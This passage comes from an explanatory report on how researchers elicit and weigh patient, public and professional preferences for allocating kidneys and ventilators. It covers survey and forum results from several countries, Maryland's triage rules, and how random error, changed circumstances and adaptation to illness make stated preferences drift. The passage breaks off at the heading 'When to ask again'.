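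Group discussions can be quite structured. The Government Analysis Function describes the decision conference, a workshop in which a facilitator helps participants explore the problem, agree on objectives and define a measurable scale for each criterion. The participants then weight the criteria, and a model calculates the results, which they can examine together to test how far the ranking depends on any one weight. *Quantified patient preferences for lifestyle intervention programs for diabetes prevention* notes that ISPOR's definition of multi-criteria analysis is broad enough to include such discussions, provided that the criteria are explicit. A forum can therefore use swing weights or pairwise comparisons and also let participants hear each other's reasons and change their minds, which surveys do not.

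The British guide separates judgements of fact from judgements of value more cleanly than most surveys do. Subject experts, in that role, advise only on how well each option performs, while "decision stakeholders" provide only preferences. For organ allocation, statisticians would predict survival after transplant, and patients, donors and the public would decide how much survival should count.

The weights depend heavily on who takes part in the workshop and who runs it. Only the decision stakeholders' preferences enter the model, so whoever appoints them has a large influence on the weights. A workshop is also too small to represent a national population, and confident speakers may sway the others. The guide suggests the Delphi method as one way to build consensus, and recommends that analysts consider representing the disagreement in the model when consensus fails. This seems safer for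 organ allocation, where a single agreed weight could hide a deep division.

The guide's advice on bias would need changing for this purpose. The guide advises facilitators to question views that seem unduly biased by asking how they relate to the organisation's strategic objectives. This may suit a government department choosing a site for a training centre. But a patient might come to a forum on organ allocation to argue that the objectives are wrong, for instance that they favour total survival over fairness to people who have waited for years. A facilitator who followed the advice would treat that argument as a bias to correct.

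## What patients, the public and professionals prefer

Researchers have used these methods with patients, clinicians and members of the public in several countries, mostly to ask about kidneys and ventilators. Most of the people they asked wanted treatment to go to patients who would benefit from it, and most favoured children or younger adults. Beyond that, the groups disagree, especially about age, waiting time, lifestyle and social role. It is often hard to tell whether they hold different values or were answering different questions.

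### Kidneys in Australia

In the Australian best-worst survey, Sypek and colleagues put the same 29 principles to the public and to professionals, so the two groups can be compared directly. The public sample was 1,082 people who finished the survey. The 206 professionals all worked in kidney transplantation or organ donation, and included 87 kidney specialists and 73 nurses or transplant coordinators. Each group's scores were scaled separately from 0 to 100, so the ranks are safer to compare than the scores.

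| Principle | Public: score (rank) | Professionals: score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for the longest waiting | 100 (1) | 81 (9) |
| Priority for the sickest | 94 (4) | 44 (20) |
| Maximise quality of life | 93 (5) | 85 (6) |
| Maximise survival | 89 (7) | 93 (2) |
| Priority for children | 80 (11) | 81 (10) |
| Best kidneys to patients with the best predicted survival | 75 (14) | 100 (1) |
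| Best kidneys to the young | 71 (15) | 90 (3) |
| Priority for registered donors | 12 (27) | 0 (28) |

Five of the public's top six principles concern fairness, while five of the professionals' top six concern getting the most out of the available kidneys. Two of the public's five fairness principles are in the table. The other three are priority for people who are difficult to transplant, equal access regardless of sex, and equal access regardless of social and economic circumstances. The two groups agree closely about children and differ most on the sickest patients. They may have interpreted "sickest" differently, since a layperson may take it to mean someone close to death and a kidney specialist may take it to mean someone likely to do badly after surgery.

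The public and professionals disagree partly about means. Both want to maximise survival, but they differ over whether to do so by giving the best kidneys to the patients with the best predicted survival. Among the public, this rule scores 14 points lower than the goal of maximising survival, while among professionals it scores highest of all. Sypek and colleagues suggest that it may take specialist knowledge to see the connection between the rule and the goal. The scores would also fit if members of the public see the connection but dislike what the rule does to patients with a poor prognosis.

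Members of the public also differed among themselves, which the averages don't show. A statistical model that grouped respondents by their pattern of answers found three classes. About 29% of the public put equal treatment first, 42% put the worst off first, and 30% favoured the young and longer survival, much as the professionals did. People under 50 were less likely than older people to be in the class that favoured the young, so self-interest doesn't explain the split well. Their odds of being in the equal-treatment class rather than that one were 2.8 times those of older people.

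### What a year of waiting is worth

In *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?*, Clark, Leech and colleagues (2012) used a discrete choice experiment to estimate how people in Britain weigh waiting time against other claims to a kidney. The respondents were 908 kidney patients, 113 healthcare professionals, 48 donors or relatives of deceased donors, and 41 carers. Each made nine choices between two candidates who differed in waiting time, tissue match, age, number of dependants and other illnesses. The table converts the results for patients and professionals into years of waiting. A value of 2 would mean that a feature gives a candidate as much priority as two extra years on the list.

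| Difference between candidates | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney survival at one year higher by 1 percentage point (better tissue match) | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| One more dependant | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| One year younger | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| No life-shortening illness besides kidney disease, instead of a moderate one | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Moderate life-shortening illness instead of a severe one | 15.3 | 19.4 |

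Clark and colleagues report statistically significant differences between patients and professionals on all five rows. But for tissue match, dependants and severe illness, the professionals' confidence interval includes the patients' estimate, so those differences may be slight or absent. The evidence for a difference on age is much stronger. These patients would put a 20-year-old ahead of an otherwise identical 65-year-old who had waited up to about 7 years longer, while the professionals would do so for a gap of up to about 22 years. The longest wait in the survey was 10 years, so in practice the professionals would always choose the 20-year-old.

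Patients also disagreed among themselves. White patients valued each percentage point of kidney survival from a better match at 1.5 years of waiting. Ethnic minority patients valued it at 0.2 years, too small to distinguish from zero. Clark and colleagues suggest this is because fewer people from ethnic minorities donate organs, so a rule that rewards close matches puts these patients at a disadvantage. Non-white patients made up about 8% of the sample, compared with 20% of British kidney patients. Weights calculated from the whole sample would therefore give their views less influence than their share of patients warrants.

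The samples of donors and carers were too small to support many conclusions. Donors and their relatives showed no detectable preference for better tissue matches or for candidates with dependants, but with 48 respondents a moderate preference could easily have been missed.

### Need against expected benefit

Like the Australian best-worst survey, a choice experiment found public concern for the sickest. Howard, Jan and colleagues (2015), in *Community preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*, asked 2,051 Australians to choose between two patients in each of 30 scenarios. Respondents gave a patient as much extra priority for having one year less to live without a transplant as for living 1.49 years longer after one, so a year of need counted for more than a year of benefit. They also favoured patients who had waited longer or were younger.

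That ratio corresponds to the multiplier of 2 in the former American lung score. If the multiplier were 1.49, the two lung patients described earlier would score about 151 and 131, so the one closer to death would still get the lung. The order would change only if the multiplier fell below 1.25. The comparison is loose, because the lung formula counted days within a single year and Howard and colleagues asked about life expectancy, but it suggests that the American formula did not differ greatly from what these Australians wanted.

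German results seem to contradict the Australian ones. Oedingen, Bartling and colleagues (2021) ran a choice experiment with 1,028 members of the public, reported in *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*. Respondents gave the most weight to good quality of life after the transplant, younger age, and having played no part in causing one's own organ failure. Urgency had no significant effect. But the experiment described urgency as the patient's chance of receiving another organ offer, whereas Howard and colleagues stated how long the patient would live without a transplant. The German question made urgency easier to overlook, because respondents had to work out that a patient with little chance of another offer may die, though the two publics may also have different preferences.

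Waiting time shows a similar problem. It mattered most to the Australian public, but had no significant effect in *Setting Organ Allocation Priorities* (2023), a choice experiment with 285 German patients and relatives recruited through a transplant patients' association. The waits in that survey were three weeks, three months and three years, while those in the British kidney survey ranged from one month to ten years. Judging by the trade-offs British patients made, three years of waiting is worth only about a fifth as much as the difference between moderate and severe life-shortening illness. A sample of 285 could miss an effect of that size. The German survey also covered all organs, and waiting means something different to a kidney patient on dialysis than to someone who needs a heart.

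In the German sample, transplant recipients gave significant weight to ten or more extra years of life, but people on the waiting list did not. Of those waiting, 73% described their daily lives as heavily restricted, compared with 17% of recipients. People who are very ill may care more about feeling better soon than about how long the improvement lasts. The evidence for this is fairly weak because it comes from fitting a separate model to each subgroup and comparing which results reached significance.

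A survey published in 2026, *Exploring Public Perspectives on Organ Donation in Makkah, Saudi Arabia*, asked 1,184 people about one criterion at a time. 88% preferred to give donated organs to the sickest patients, and 57% to those who had waited longest. 59% chose recipients under 18, but that question had no option for people who thought age unimportant. Respondents never had to choose between criteria, so the survey shows that concern for the sickest is widespread but gives little evidence of how strong it is.

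### Conduct, dependants and social role

Many people want to take patients' behaviour into account, though the result depends heavily on the question asked. Among the German patients and relatives, compliance, meaning whether a candidate reliably follows treatment, counted most. Being rarely compliant had a coefficient of −2.5, compared with about 0.5 for gaining ten or fifteen years of life instead of five. *Setting Organ Allocation Priorities* links this to patients' view of an organ as a gift that someone else could have received. Compliance also predicts whether the organ will survive, so respondents could give non-compliant candidates lower priority without wanting to punish them.

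Blame for past conduct is harder to explain in this way, but the German public also took it into account. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, a 2025 survey of 172 people about allocating livers, found that most respondents would prioritise patients who had drunk less in the past and those likely to drink less in future. Most considered past crime, future crime and future contribution to society irrelevant.

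The Australian best-worst survey reversed the lifestyle question, asking how important it was to give patients equal access regardless of whether their past lifestyle had contributed to their kidney disease. This scored 26 with the public and 42 with professionals. A low score could mean that people want to penalise unhealthy living, or only that they care more about other principles. Sypek and colleagues acknowledge that giving priority to patients whose lifestyle had not contributed might have scored differently.

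Lifestyle is missing from the British kidney results for another reason, which is that Clark and colleagues left it out on medical advice. Compliance and "self-inflicted" illness both ranked highly in a pilot with 60 responses, but medical advisers said that alcohol and drugs rarely cause kidney failure, and that doctors would not transplant patients they expected to be non-compliant. These may be good reasons, but the pilot respondents cared about both factors, so their absence from the results is not evidence of indifference. Clark and colleagues also dropped employment status, which clinicians had helped choose as an attribute, after respondents objected that it discriminated against retired people and those too ill to work.

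Having dependants is the social role with the broadest support. The Australian public and British patients and professionals all gave higher priority to candidates with dependants. But in the interviews with British patients in *Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation*, having children or other dependants was one of the lowest-rated factors, even though patients brought it up repeatedly. People may be reluctant to endorse it as a rule but find it hard to ignore when they picture two particular patients.

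### The Maryland forums

The most thorough attempt to learn how a community would allocate ventilators, and whether it would ever take one away from a patient, predates COVID-19. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Daugherty Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) describes 15 half-day forums held across Maryland between May 2012 and May 2014, with 324 participants. Eight forums were for the public and seven for people who worked in health care or disaster response. The organisers kept the groups apart so that perceived expertise would not sway the discussion.

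The researchers recruited laypeople through advertisements, flyers and community networks, and offered them a gift card worth $50 to $100. The group was varied but not representative. Of the laypeople who answered the background questions, 29% were Black, 63% had a college degree and 63% were Democrats. Forty-one percent had been on a ventilator or were close to someone who had.

Participants read a background document about a severe influenza pandemic and completed a survey. In groups of five to nine, with a trained facilitator, they discussed what to do when there are too few ventilators for the patients who need them, and then whether staff should ever move a ventilator from one patient to another when both would die without it. Each group questioned a panel of experts, whom the organisers had told to keep to the facts, then talked again and completed a second survey. The table shows answers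 from the second survey.

| Principle | Use often or always: public | Use often or always: professionals | Use first: public | Use first: professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to survive the current illness | 69% | 77% | 35% | 23% |
| Likely to live longest afterwards | 50% | 74% | 29% | 55% |
| Lived through fewest stages of life | 31% | 25% | 3% | 3% |
| Value to others in the pandemic | 48% | 47% | 19% | 13% |
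| First come, first served | 24% | 14% | 12% | 4% |
| Lottery | 2% | 10% | 1% | 3% |

Both groups gave most support to survival, but professionals were far more likely to start with long-term survival. Neither group thought survival should be the only criterion. Nearly half of each group wanted value to others to count often or always, though participants in the discussions meant different things by it. Some meant workers needed during the pandemic, while others meant people with skills that would help rebuild society afterwards.

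Daugherty Biddison and colleagues also found differences by race. After adjusting for other characteristics, African American participants had about a third of white participants' odds of wanting to use long-term survival often or always, and 2.4 times their odds of favouring first come, first served. In the discussions, laypeople worried that an emergency would reproduce existing inequalities, such as those between insured and uninsured patients. Someone with that worry has reason to distrust a rule that favours people who were already healthier.

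Many laypeople first tried to avoid the dilemma. "Can't they build more ventilators?" one asked. Taking a ventilator away from a patient troubled them most. After discussion, 58% of the public and 79% of professionals accepted that staff should sometimes do this. Laypeople tended to doubt it was morally acceptable, especially when the patient was not getting worse. Professionals were more concerned about distress to staff and the legal consequences.

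Views also changed most visibly on this question. Of the people who answered it both before and after the discussion, 122 (49.8%) changed their answers. Daugherty Biddison and colleagues do not break this figure down by direction, so it doesn't show that discussion made people more willing to reallocate. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion, and some people change their answers even without one. Still, because about half of these people changed their answers within a few hours, a single survey on this question would be a poor basis for policy.

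### From the forums to a rule

Two expert meetings in early 2015 turned the findings into recommendations, which led to statewide rules for Maryland. *Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources* (Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2017) sets out these rules. Each patient receives 1 to 4 points for short-term prognosis, which for adults is based on SOFA, a measure of organ failure. Patients who are likely to die of another illness within a year receive 3 more points. The patient with the fewest points gets the ventilator. Age breaks ties, in four bands from under 50 to 85 and over, and chance decides any that remain.

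Many of these rules follow the views expressed in the forums. Survival comes first, and the number of life stages a patient has lived through, which had little support as a leading principle, is used only to break ties. Because of concerns about adding to existing disadvantage, the rules ignore mild and moderate chronic illnesses, which are more common among poor people. Staff may withdraw a ventilator only after a minimum trial period, unless the patient declines sharply.

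On other points the experts disagreed with the public. They recommended a lottery over first come, first served wherever possible, although 82% of forum participants said that a lottery should rarely or never be used. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the survey did not ask about a lottery among patients who were otherwise equal. The experts also rejected social worth as a criterion, despite public support for considering a patient's value to others. They did take some account of that value in their age bands, which gave adults up to 49 the same priority as children, partly because children and elderly relatives depend on those adults. Many laypeople wanted to be able to give their ventilator to a loved one. The experts ruled this out and advised officials to acknowledge the impulse and explain why it could not be allowed. Daugherty-Biddison and colleagues defend such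 departures from public opinion by arguing that it varies and cannot by itself settle what is right.

A revision after the pandemic began moved the rules further from what forum participants preferred. It removed long-term survival, the principle that the largest share of them had put first, and kept the lottery, which hardly anyone had put first. Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network's *Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (2022) came out of talks between five hospital systems, the ethics network and two organisations that represent older and disabled people. It dropped age as a tie-breaker, in line with a commitment not to breach civil rights law, and replaced the criterion of death within a year with death before leaving hospital. If a 40-year-old and a 75-year-old had the same score, the 2017 rules gave the ventilator to the 40-year-old. Under the 2022 rules, the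 triage team looks for any further clinical sign of who is more likely to leave hospital alive, and draws lots if it finds none.

### Ventilators and intensive care during COVID-19

Surveys during the pandemic found more support for using age than the forums had. In *General Public Preferences for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources During COVID-19*, respondents divided ventilators among age groups of patients with equally severe symptoms. An equal split would have given each group ten. On average, respondents gave more than that to every group under 40 and fewer to people aged 60 or over.

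The design of the task probably explains some of the contrast with Maryland. The groups differed only in age, so anyone who wanted to save more years of life had to choose the younger group. The Maryland forums listed long-term survival and life stages as separate principles, and participants mainly supported survival.

People often mention age even when an open question does not steer them towards it. *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* asked 525 people in a representative British sample to name features that should or should not count. The features they most often considered relevant included age, general health, prospect of recovery, dependants and severity of symptoms. In a second survey, 505 people judged whether each of 30 of the features should count for a patient, against the patient, or neither.

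Choice experiments don't let respondents say that a factor should be excluded. In *Who Gets the Last Bed?*, Street, Street and Flynn (2021) asked 306 Australians to imagine sitting on a panel allocating the final intensive care bed. Respondents picked the more deserving patient in each of 14 pairs, based on age, occupation, caring responsibilities, previous health and prognosis. Someone who objected to using occupation could ignore it but not state the objection, so researchers need a model to distinguish principled objections from a lack of interest.

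### Different people or different questions

The strongest evidence that groups differ comes from studies that used the same questions for each group. In Australia, Britain and Maryland, professionals and others gave different answers to identical surveys. Differences between countries are less certain when the surveys also described urgency or waiting differently.

*Transplant Physicians' Preferences in Deceased Organ Allocation* (Oedingen, Bartling and colleagues, 2023) gave 57 transplant physicians nearly the same choices that the German public had faced in another survey, leaving out only the patient's own role in causing the organ failure. Like the public, the physicians cared most about youth and quality of life, and gave urgency little weight. The main difference was that physicians valued years of life gained nearly as much as quality of life, while the public valued them less. The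 two groups agreed much more closely than in Australia, either because German doctors and laypeople are more alike than Australian ones or because short descriptions of patients bring out less disagreement than a list of principles does. The physicians' survey was a small pilot, so the similarity is only suggestive.

In March 2018, Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues repeated the Maryland procedure with 30 people in Central Texas, about half of them Hispanic (*Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation*, 2020). The Texas participants shared the Maryland participants' concern with fairness but spoke much more readily about obligations to family. Thirty people cannot represent a region, but both groups were asked the same question, so the difference is more likely to reflect the people than the question.

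Preferences about age are the hardest to interpret, because a preference for the young may partly be a preference for longer survival. The British kidney survey did not state life expectancy, so professionals may have used age to estimate it. That would help explain why age counted three times as much for them as for patients. The Maryland results fit this explanation, since professionals there cared more than laypeople about long-term survival and slightly less about life stages. But the German physicians could see how many years each patient would gain, and being 25 still had the largest effect on their choices. Survival therefore seems to explain only part of the preference for youth. If a score already includes predicted survival, extra points for youth would count some of the same benefit twice.

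## How preferences drift

Most of the surveys described so far ask each person each question only once. A committee that turns the results into weights assumes that the same people would give much the same answers a month later. Some would not, for three different reasons. The first is random error, as when a tired respondent misreads a number or picks a patient without having a real preference. The second is a change of circumstances, such as falling ill, getting used to an illness or learning something new. The third is that people reconsider their values and decide that a principle they used to favour is wrong.

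### Why the cause matters

Suppose a respondent gives a kidney to the patient who would gain more years of life, but a month later sees the same pair and picks the one who has waited longer. If the change is random error, neither answer is better, and the designer of an allocation score should ask several more times and average the answers. But if the respondent was persuaded by the case for rewarding long waits, the later answer replaces the earlier one. Averaging would then be a mistake, because a weight halfway between the two would reflect a view the respondent never held.

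Changes in preference are harder to deal with when the respondent's circumstances have also changed. Someone who started dialysis between two surveys now knows what waiting is like, which is a reason to trust their later answer, though their new personal stake in the result calls for caution. The designer has to decide whose experience should inform the score and recruit enough people with that experience, because asking more often won't settle the question.

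### What random error does to a survey

The effect of pure error is easy to calculate. Suppose that 60% of a population truly prefer patient A and 40% prefer patient B, and that each answer has a probability of 0.15 of coming out the wrong way round. The observed share for A combines A's supporters who answer correctly with B's supporters who slip:

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.57

The survey shows a 57/43 split. In general, if the true share is p and the probability of a flip is e,

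observed share = 0.5 + (p − 0.5)(1 − 2e)

With e at 0.15, the last factor is 0.7, so A's lead over an even split shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7. The same option keeps its majority as long as e is below one half and is the same for everyone. A researcher who knows e can also use the formula to calculate the original 60%.

The answers of any one person are much less reliable. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

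0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

If people give an answer that doesn't match their view on a yes-or-no question 15% of the time, about a quarter of them would contradict themselves in a second survey without having changed their minds. The same share of participants in the Maryland forums would have changed an answer even without any discussion. Asking three times and taking the majority answer would cut the error rate to about 6%.

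Repeated questions also allow researchers to estimate the error rate. If a share a of people give the same answer twice within a short time, then

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

which gives 0.15 when a is 0.745. The short interval matters, because over a longer one some of the disagreement could come from real changes of mind.

This assumes that errors are equally common among A's and B's supporters. If A's supporters choose B by mistake 25% of the time and B's supporters choose A by mistake only 5% of the time, A's observed share is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.47, so B appears to win even though 60% of respondents prefer A. Error rates might differ in this way if A's claim depended on several attributes together and B's on a single striking one.

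### The same kidney choices, ten times over

An error rate of 0.15 is close to what researchers have measured for difficult kidney choices. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) recruited 30 people online for one study and 82 for another. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs per session. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once in the smaller study and twice in the larger. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make these pairs harder to recognise. Many participants dropped out, so the results cover only the 19 people in the smaller study and 52 in the larger who answered at least 300 of the 600 questions.

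Stability here means the percentage of a person's answers to a repeated pair that favoured the patient they chose more often, so it ranges from 50% to 100%. In the larger study, three of the repeated pairs were uncontroversial, with over 99% of all answers favouring the same patient, and average stability on these was 99.0% to 99.6%. On the three pairs that divided participants, it was 85.8% to 87.9%. The gap was narrower in the smaller study, with 99.0% to 99.5% on the uncontroversial pairs and 89.7% to 95.3% on the supposedly controversial ones, but only one of those three pairs divided people much.

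In one of the hard pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant, had waited 5 years and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependants, had waited 3 years, was obese and would be able to work longer hours than A. Participants chose A in 52.9% of their answers, and average stability was 86.4%. Boerstler and colleagues argue that this much instability makes it hard to be certain that A is the preferred patient. But random error that affects both sides equally pulls a majority towards an even split, so it wouldn't by itself cast doubt on A's lead. Correcting for it would raise A's share to about 54%. The small sample of 52 people is a better reason for doubt.

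Individuals also varied widely around these averages. Five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs, while some answered a hard pair no more consistently than if they had chosen at random.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. In the larger study, participants could confirm each choice or go back, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. On the hard pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair just described, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the rest. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either, since people were 99% stable on an easy pair that differed in all five features.

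The difficulty of the choice was a better explanation for unstable answers. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then used these weights to score both patients in a pair. Answers were less stable when the two scores were closer. The logit formula behind discrete choice experiments predicts the same pattern. In the earlier example, it predicted that patient B would be chosen about 55% of the time. A respondent who made each choice with those odds would repeat their answer only about half the time.

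It is hard to design a survey that is both stable and informative. Easy pairs produce steady answers but reveal little about how people weigh attributes against each other, because almost any set of weights favours the same patient. Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult pairs give the most information about where a person's choice switches from one patient to the other. They also note that someone who is indifferent between two patients can choose differently each time without being inconsistent. A "no preference" option would help identify these people, but one of the patients must still be chosen to receive the kidney.

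To test whether people applied different rules on different days, which the repeated pairs can't show, Boerstler and colleagues trained a statistical model on each person's answers from each session. They then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs. For models trained on artificial answers that always followed a fixed rule, the figure was 88.6%. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap as evidence that people changed how they decided between sessions.

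That conclusion goes a little too far, because the fixed rule made no errors. Someone with constant values who often made mistakes on hard pairs would also produce models that agreed less than 88.6% of the time. Models of different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only slightly less often than models of the same person. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the same-person models each drew on one session, while the others drew on all of a person's sessions. With less data, the single-session models would disagree more even if the person's views never changed.

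### A larger study and the effect of time

Several of the same researchers repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). They analysed 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. The patients now differed in up to eight features, including past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Their answers were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Less consistent answers were again associated with greater difficulty and longer response times.

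The more time passed between two of a person's sessions, the less the models from those sessions agreed. Random error would not produce this pattern unless people also became more careless over time. Some people's preferences therefore probably changed within two weeks. The correlation between elapsed time and agreement was only −0.12, so the change was small on average.

Keswani and colleagues also divided participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their models. The 147 people above the median on both (the stable group) relied increasingly on the feature they considered most important. The 153 below it on both (the unstable group) kept using many features and changed how much weight they gave each one. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group.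 In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as the questions went on. Splitting at the median guarantees that half the sample counts as unstable on each measure, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is.

The people who simplified their choices may have been getting tired, in which case a designer should rely on their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons, as the interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) do.

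### Wishes about treatment at the end of life

Clinical researchers have long studied how preferences change. Advance directives, in which people state what treatment they would want if they became unable to speak for themselves, are useful only if those wishes last. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 59 studies that followed people's wishes over time, 24 of which had usable figures. In 17 of the 24, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. The preferences of hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients were generally more stable than those of older adults without serious illness, and wishes to refuse treatment were more stable than wishes to receive it.

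A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It covered 25 later studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of them, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. The two reviews disagree partly because they count change differently. Murali and colleagues counted anyone who changed even once, and among the better studies, each additional assessment raised the share who changed by about 7 percentage points. They take this to mean that preferences are highly dynamic and that studies with only two assessments miss many of the changes.

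But asking more often also creates more chances for random errors. The table shows how many people would seem to change their minds on a yes-or-no question if nobody's wishes changed but each answer had a 15% chance of being wrong.

| Times asked | People whose answers differ at least once |
|---|---|
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 38% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 7 | 68% |

Researchers in the reviewed studies asked patients about their preferences between two and seven times. A study with five rounds of questions could therefore report that most patients had changed their preferences even if none had. If preferences were drifting steadily, longer studies should also find more change. Murali and colleagues found no association between change and length of follow-up, although that analysis included only 15 studies.

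Error is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some of the changes varied with patients' health, mood and understanding of their illness. In one study, people who misjudged their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. In another, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to start putting quality of life ahead of length of life. A doctor would respond to these changes differently, by correcting the patient's misunderstanding in the first case and treating the patient's distress in the second.

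A stay in hospital can change people's wishes temporarily. Older Americans wanted less life-sustaining treatment about two weeks after leaving hospital than they had before, but several months later their wishes had almost returned to the earlier level. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports a similar dip among frail older people followed for 24 weeks. The share who considered it important to extend their lives fell from 43% to 32%, then rose to 39%. Only 61% of participants gave a stable answer about extending life, compared with at least 80% for each of the other five goals, such as being comfortable and remaining independent. Researchers who survey recently discharged patients could easily mistake such temporary wishes for lasting ones.

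Some studies over longer periods found less change. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) found that 86% of 85 older people in Granada had the same preferences after 18 months. Illness and the death of a relative affected stability, but a hospital stay did not. In *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021) looked at whether 5,646 older Americans had asked in their living wills to limit treatment. Over eight years, 700 of them (12%) changed this request. That probably understates how many changed their minds, since leaving a document alone takes no effort.

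New information can change people's opinions even when their health stays the same. *Heterogeneity and changes in preferences for dying at home* describes an experiment in which 183 Dutch adults read or watched stories about dying in different places. Afterwards they viewed dying at home less favourably and dying in a hospice more favourably. The stories may have taught them something about end-of-life care, or may only have affected them emotionally. Similarly, a designer who gives respondents more background on transplantation has to make sure that it informs them without steering them.

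Exact trade-offs seem less stable than broad priorities. In *Measuring preferences for analgesic treatment for cancer pain*, participants repeated a choice experiment after three months. Agreement between the two rounds had a kappa of only 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet 88% of those who had given pain relief at least half of the total importance still ranked it first or second. This instability is a problem for composite allocation scores, which need exact trade-offs.

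### Getting used to illness

People who become ill may also change the standards by which they judge their lives, which researchers call response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to 1979, when Howard and colleagues studied a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews they considered the course beneficial. The researchers suspected that the course had changed what participants counted as dogmatic, so they had people rate their earlier selves again by the new standard.

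*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* distinguishes three forms of response shift. In recalibration, people change what the points on a scale mean to them. For example, a patient who scored his pain as 8 before radiation therapy and 5 after it might later decide that the 8 should have been a 6, which reduces his improvement from three points to one. In reprioritisation, people change how much different parts of life matter to them, as when someone who can no longer work comes to care more about family. In reconceptualisation, the concept changes, so "health" might come to mean being free of pain rather than being fit. Reprioritisation may be a reason to change the weights in an allocation score, while recalibration is a measurement problem to correct.

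Response shifts are difficult to prove. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 studies that used interviews and similar methods, reports that researchers inferred a shift in all 14 but noted other possible explanations in 10. A patient who revises an old pain score might just be misremembering the pain.

The best-known kidney example largely avoids the problem of memory. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, the devices beeped at random times, and participants rated their mood at that moment from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Patients averaged 0.70 and healthy people 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the healthy group imagined being on dialysis, they predicted an average mood of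 −0.38.

The patients, who had been on dialysis for 3.3 years on average, also misjudged the effect of their illness. They thought their mood would have averaged 1.16 if they had never had kidney disease, well above what the healthy people reported. Their experience made them accurate about life on dialysis but not about life without it. Riis and colleagues concede that patients might rate the same moment higher than healthy people would, calling it "very pleasant" rather than "slightly pleasant". They also note that people value things other than mood.

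The estimated benefit of a transplant can depend on whether patients or healthy people rate life on dialysis. Riis and colleagues cite an earlier study in which patients rated the quality of life on dialysis at 0.56 and healthy people estimated it at 0.39. If a transplant restored full health, each year with it would add 0.44 QALYs by the patients' rating and 0.61, or 39% more, by the healthy people's estimate.

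Patients' own ratings are not automatically the right ones to use. *Whom should we ask?* collects arguments on both sides, including the objection that a contented slave still has an interest in freedom. Similarly, someone may adapt cheerfully to three dialysis sessions a week and still have lost a great deal. The difference between patients' and the public's ratings also depends on which health state each group is asked to rate. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* cites a meta-analysis in which the two groups gave almost identical values when both rated hypothetical health states. Patients gave higher values only when they rated their own state and the public rated a hypothetical one.

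### From one's own care to other people's place in line

Only part of this evidence applies to allocation. Random error and the difficulty of close decisions affect both kinds of preference, so a designer should expect noisy answers from both patients and the public. Adaptation applies indirectly. It changes how bad people think life on dialysis is, which matters to anyone who wants organs to go where they do the most good. It doesn't by itself change whether people think doing the most good should take priority over helping those who have waited longest.

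Changes in what people want for themselves are the least applicable to allocation, since a patient can stop wanting intensive care without thinking that others have a weaker claim to it. Studies of end-of-life care are therefore a poor basis for estimating how quickly allocation weights go out of date. Illness may still affect views about allocation, through experience or self-interest. In the German survey, transplant recipients valued extra years of life and people on the waiting list did not, which is consistent with such an effect. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show that anyone's view changed after a transplant. The kidney studies by Boerstler, Keswani and their colleagues followed the same people, but only for a couple of weeks, and the participants were laypeople with nothing at stake.

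Drift in the two kinds of preference also calls for different remedies. Murali and colleagues recommend that doctors rely less on documents written in advance and prepare patients and families to decide when a decision is needed. A transplant candidate can likewise reconsider a higher-risk kidney when the offer arrives. This approach doesn't work for a composite allocation score, because its weights are fixed in advance.

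### When to ask again

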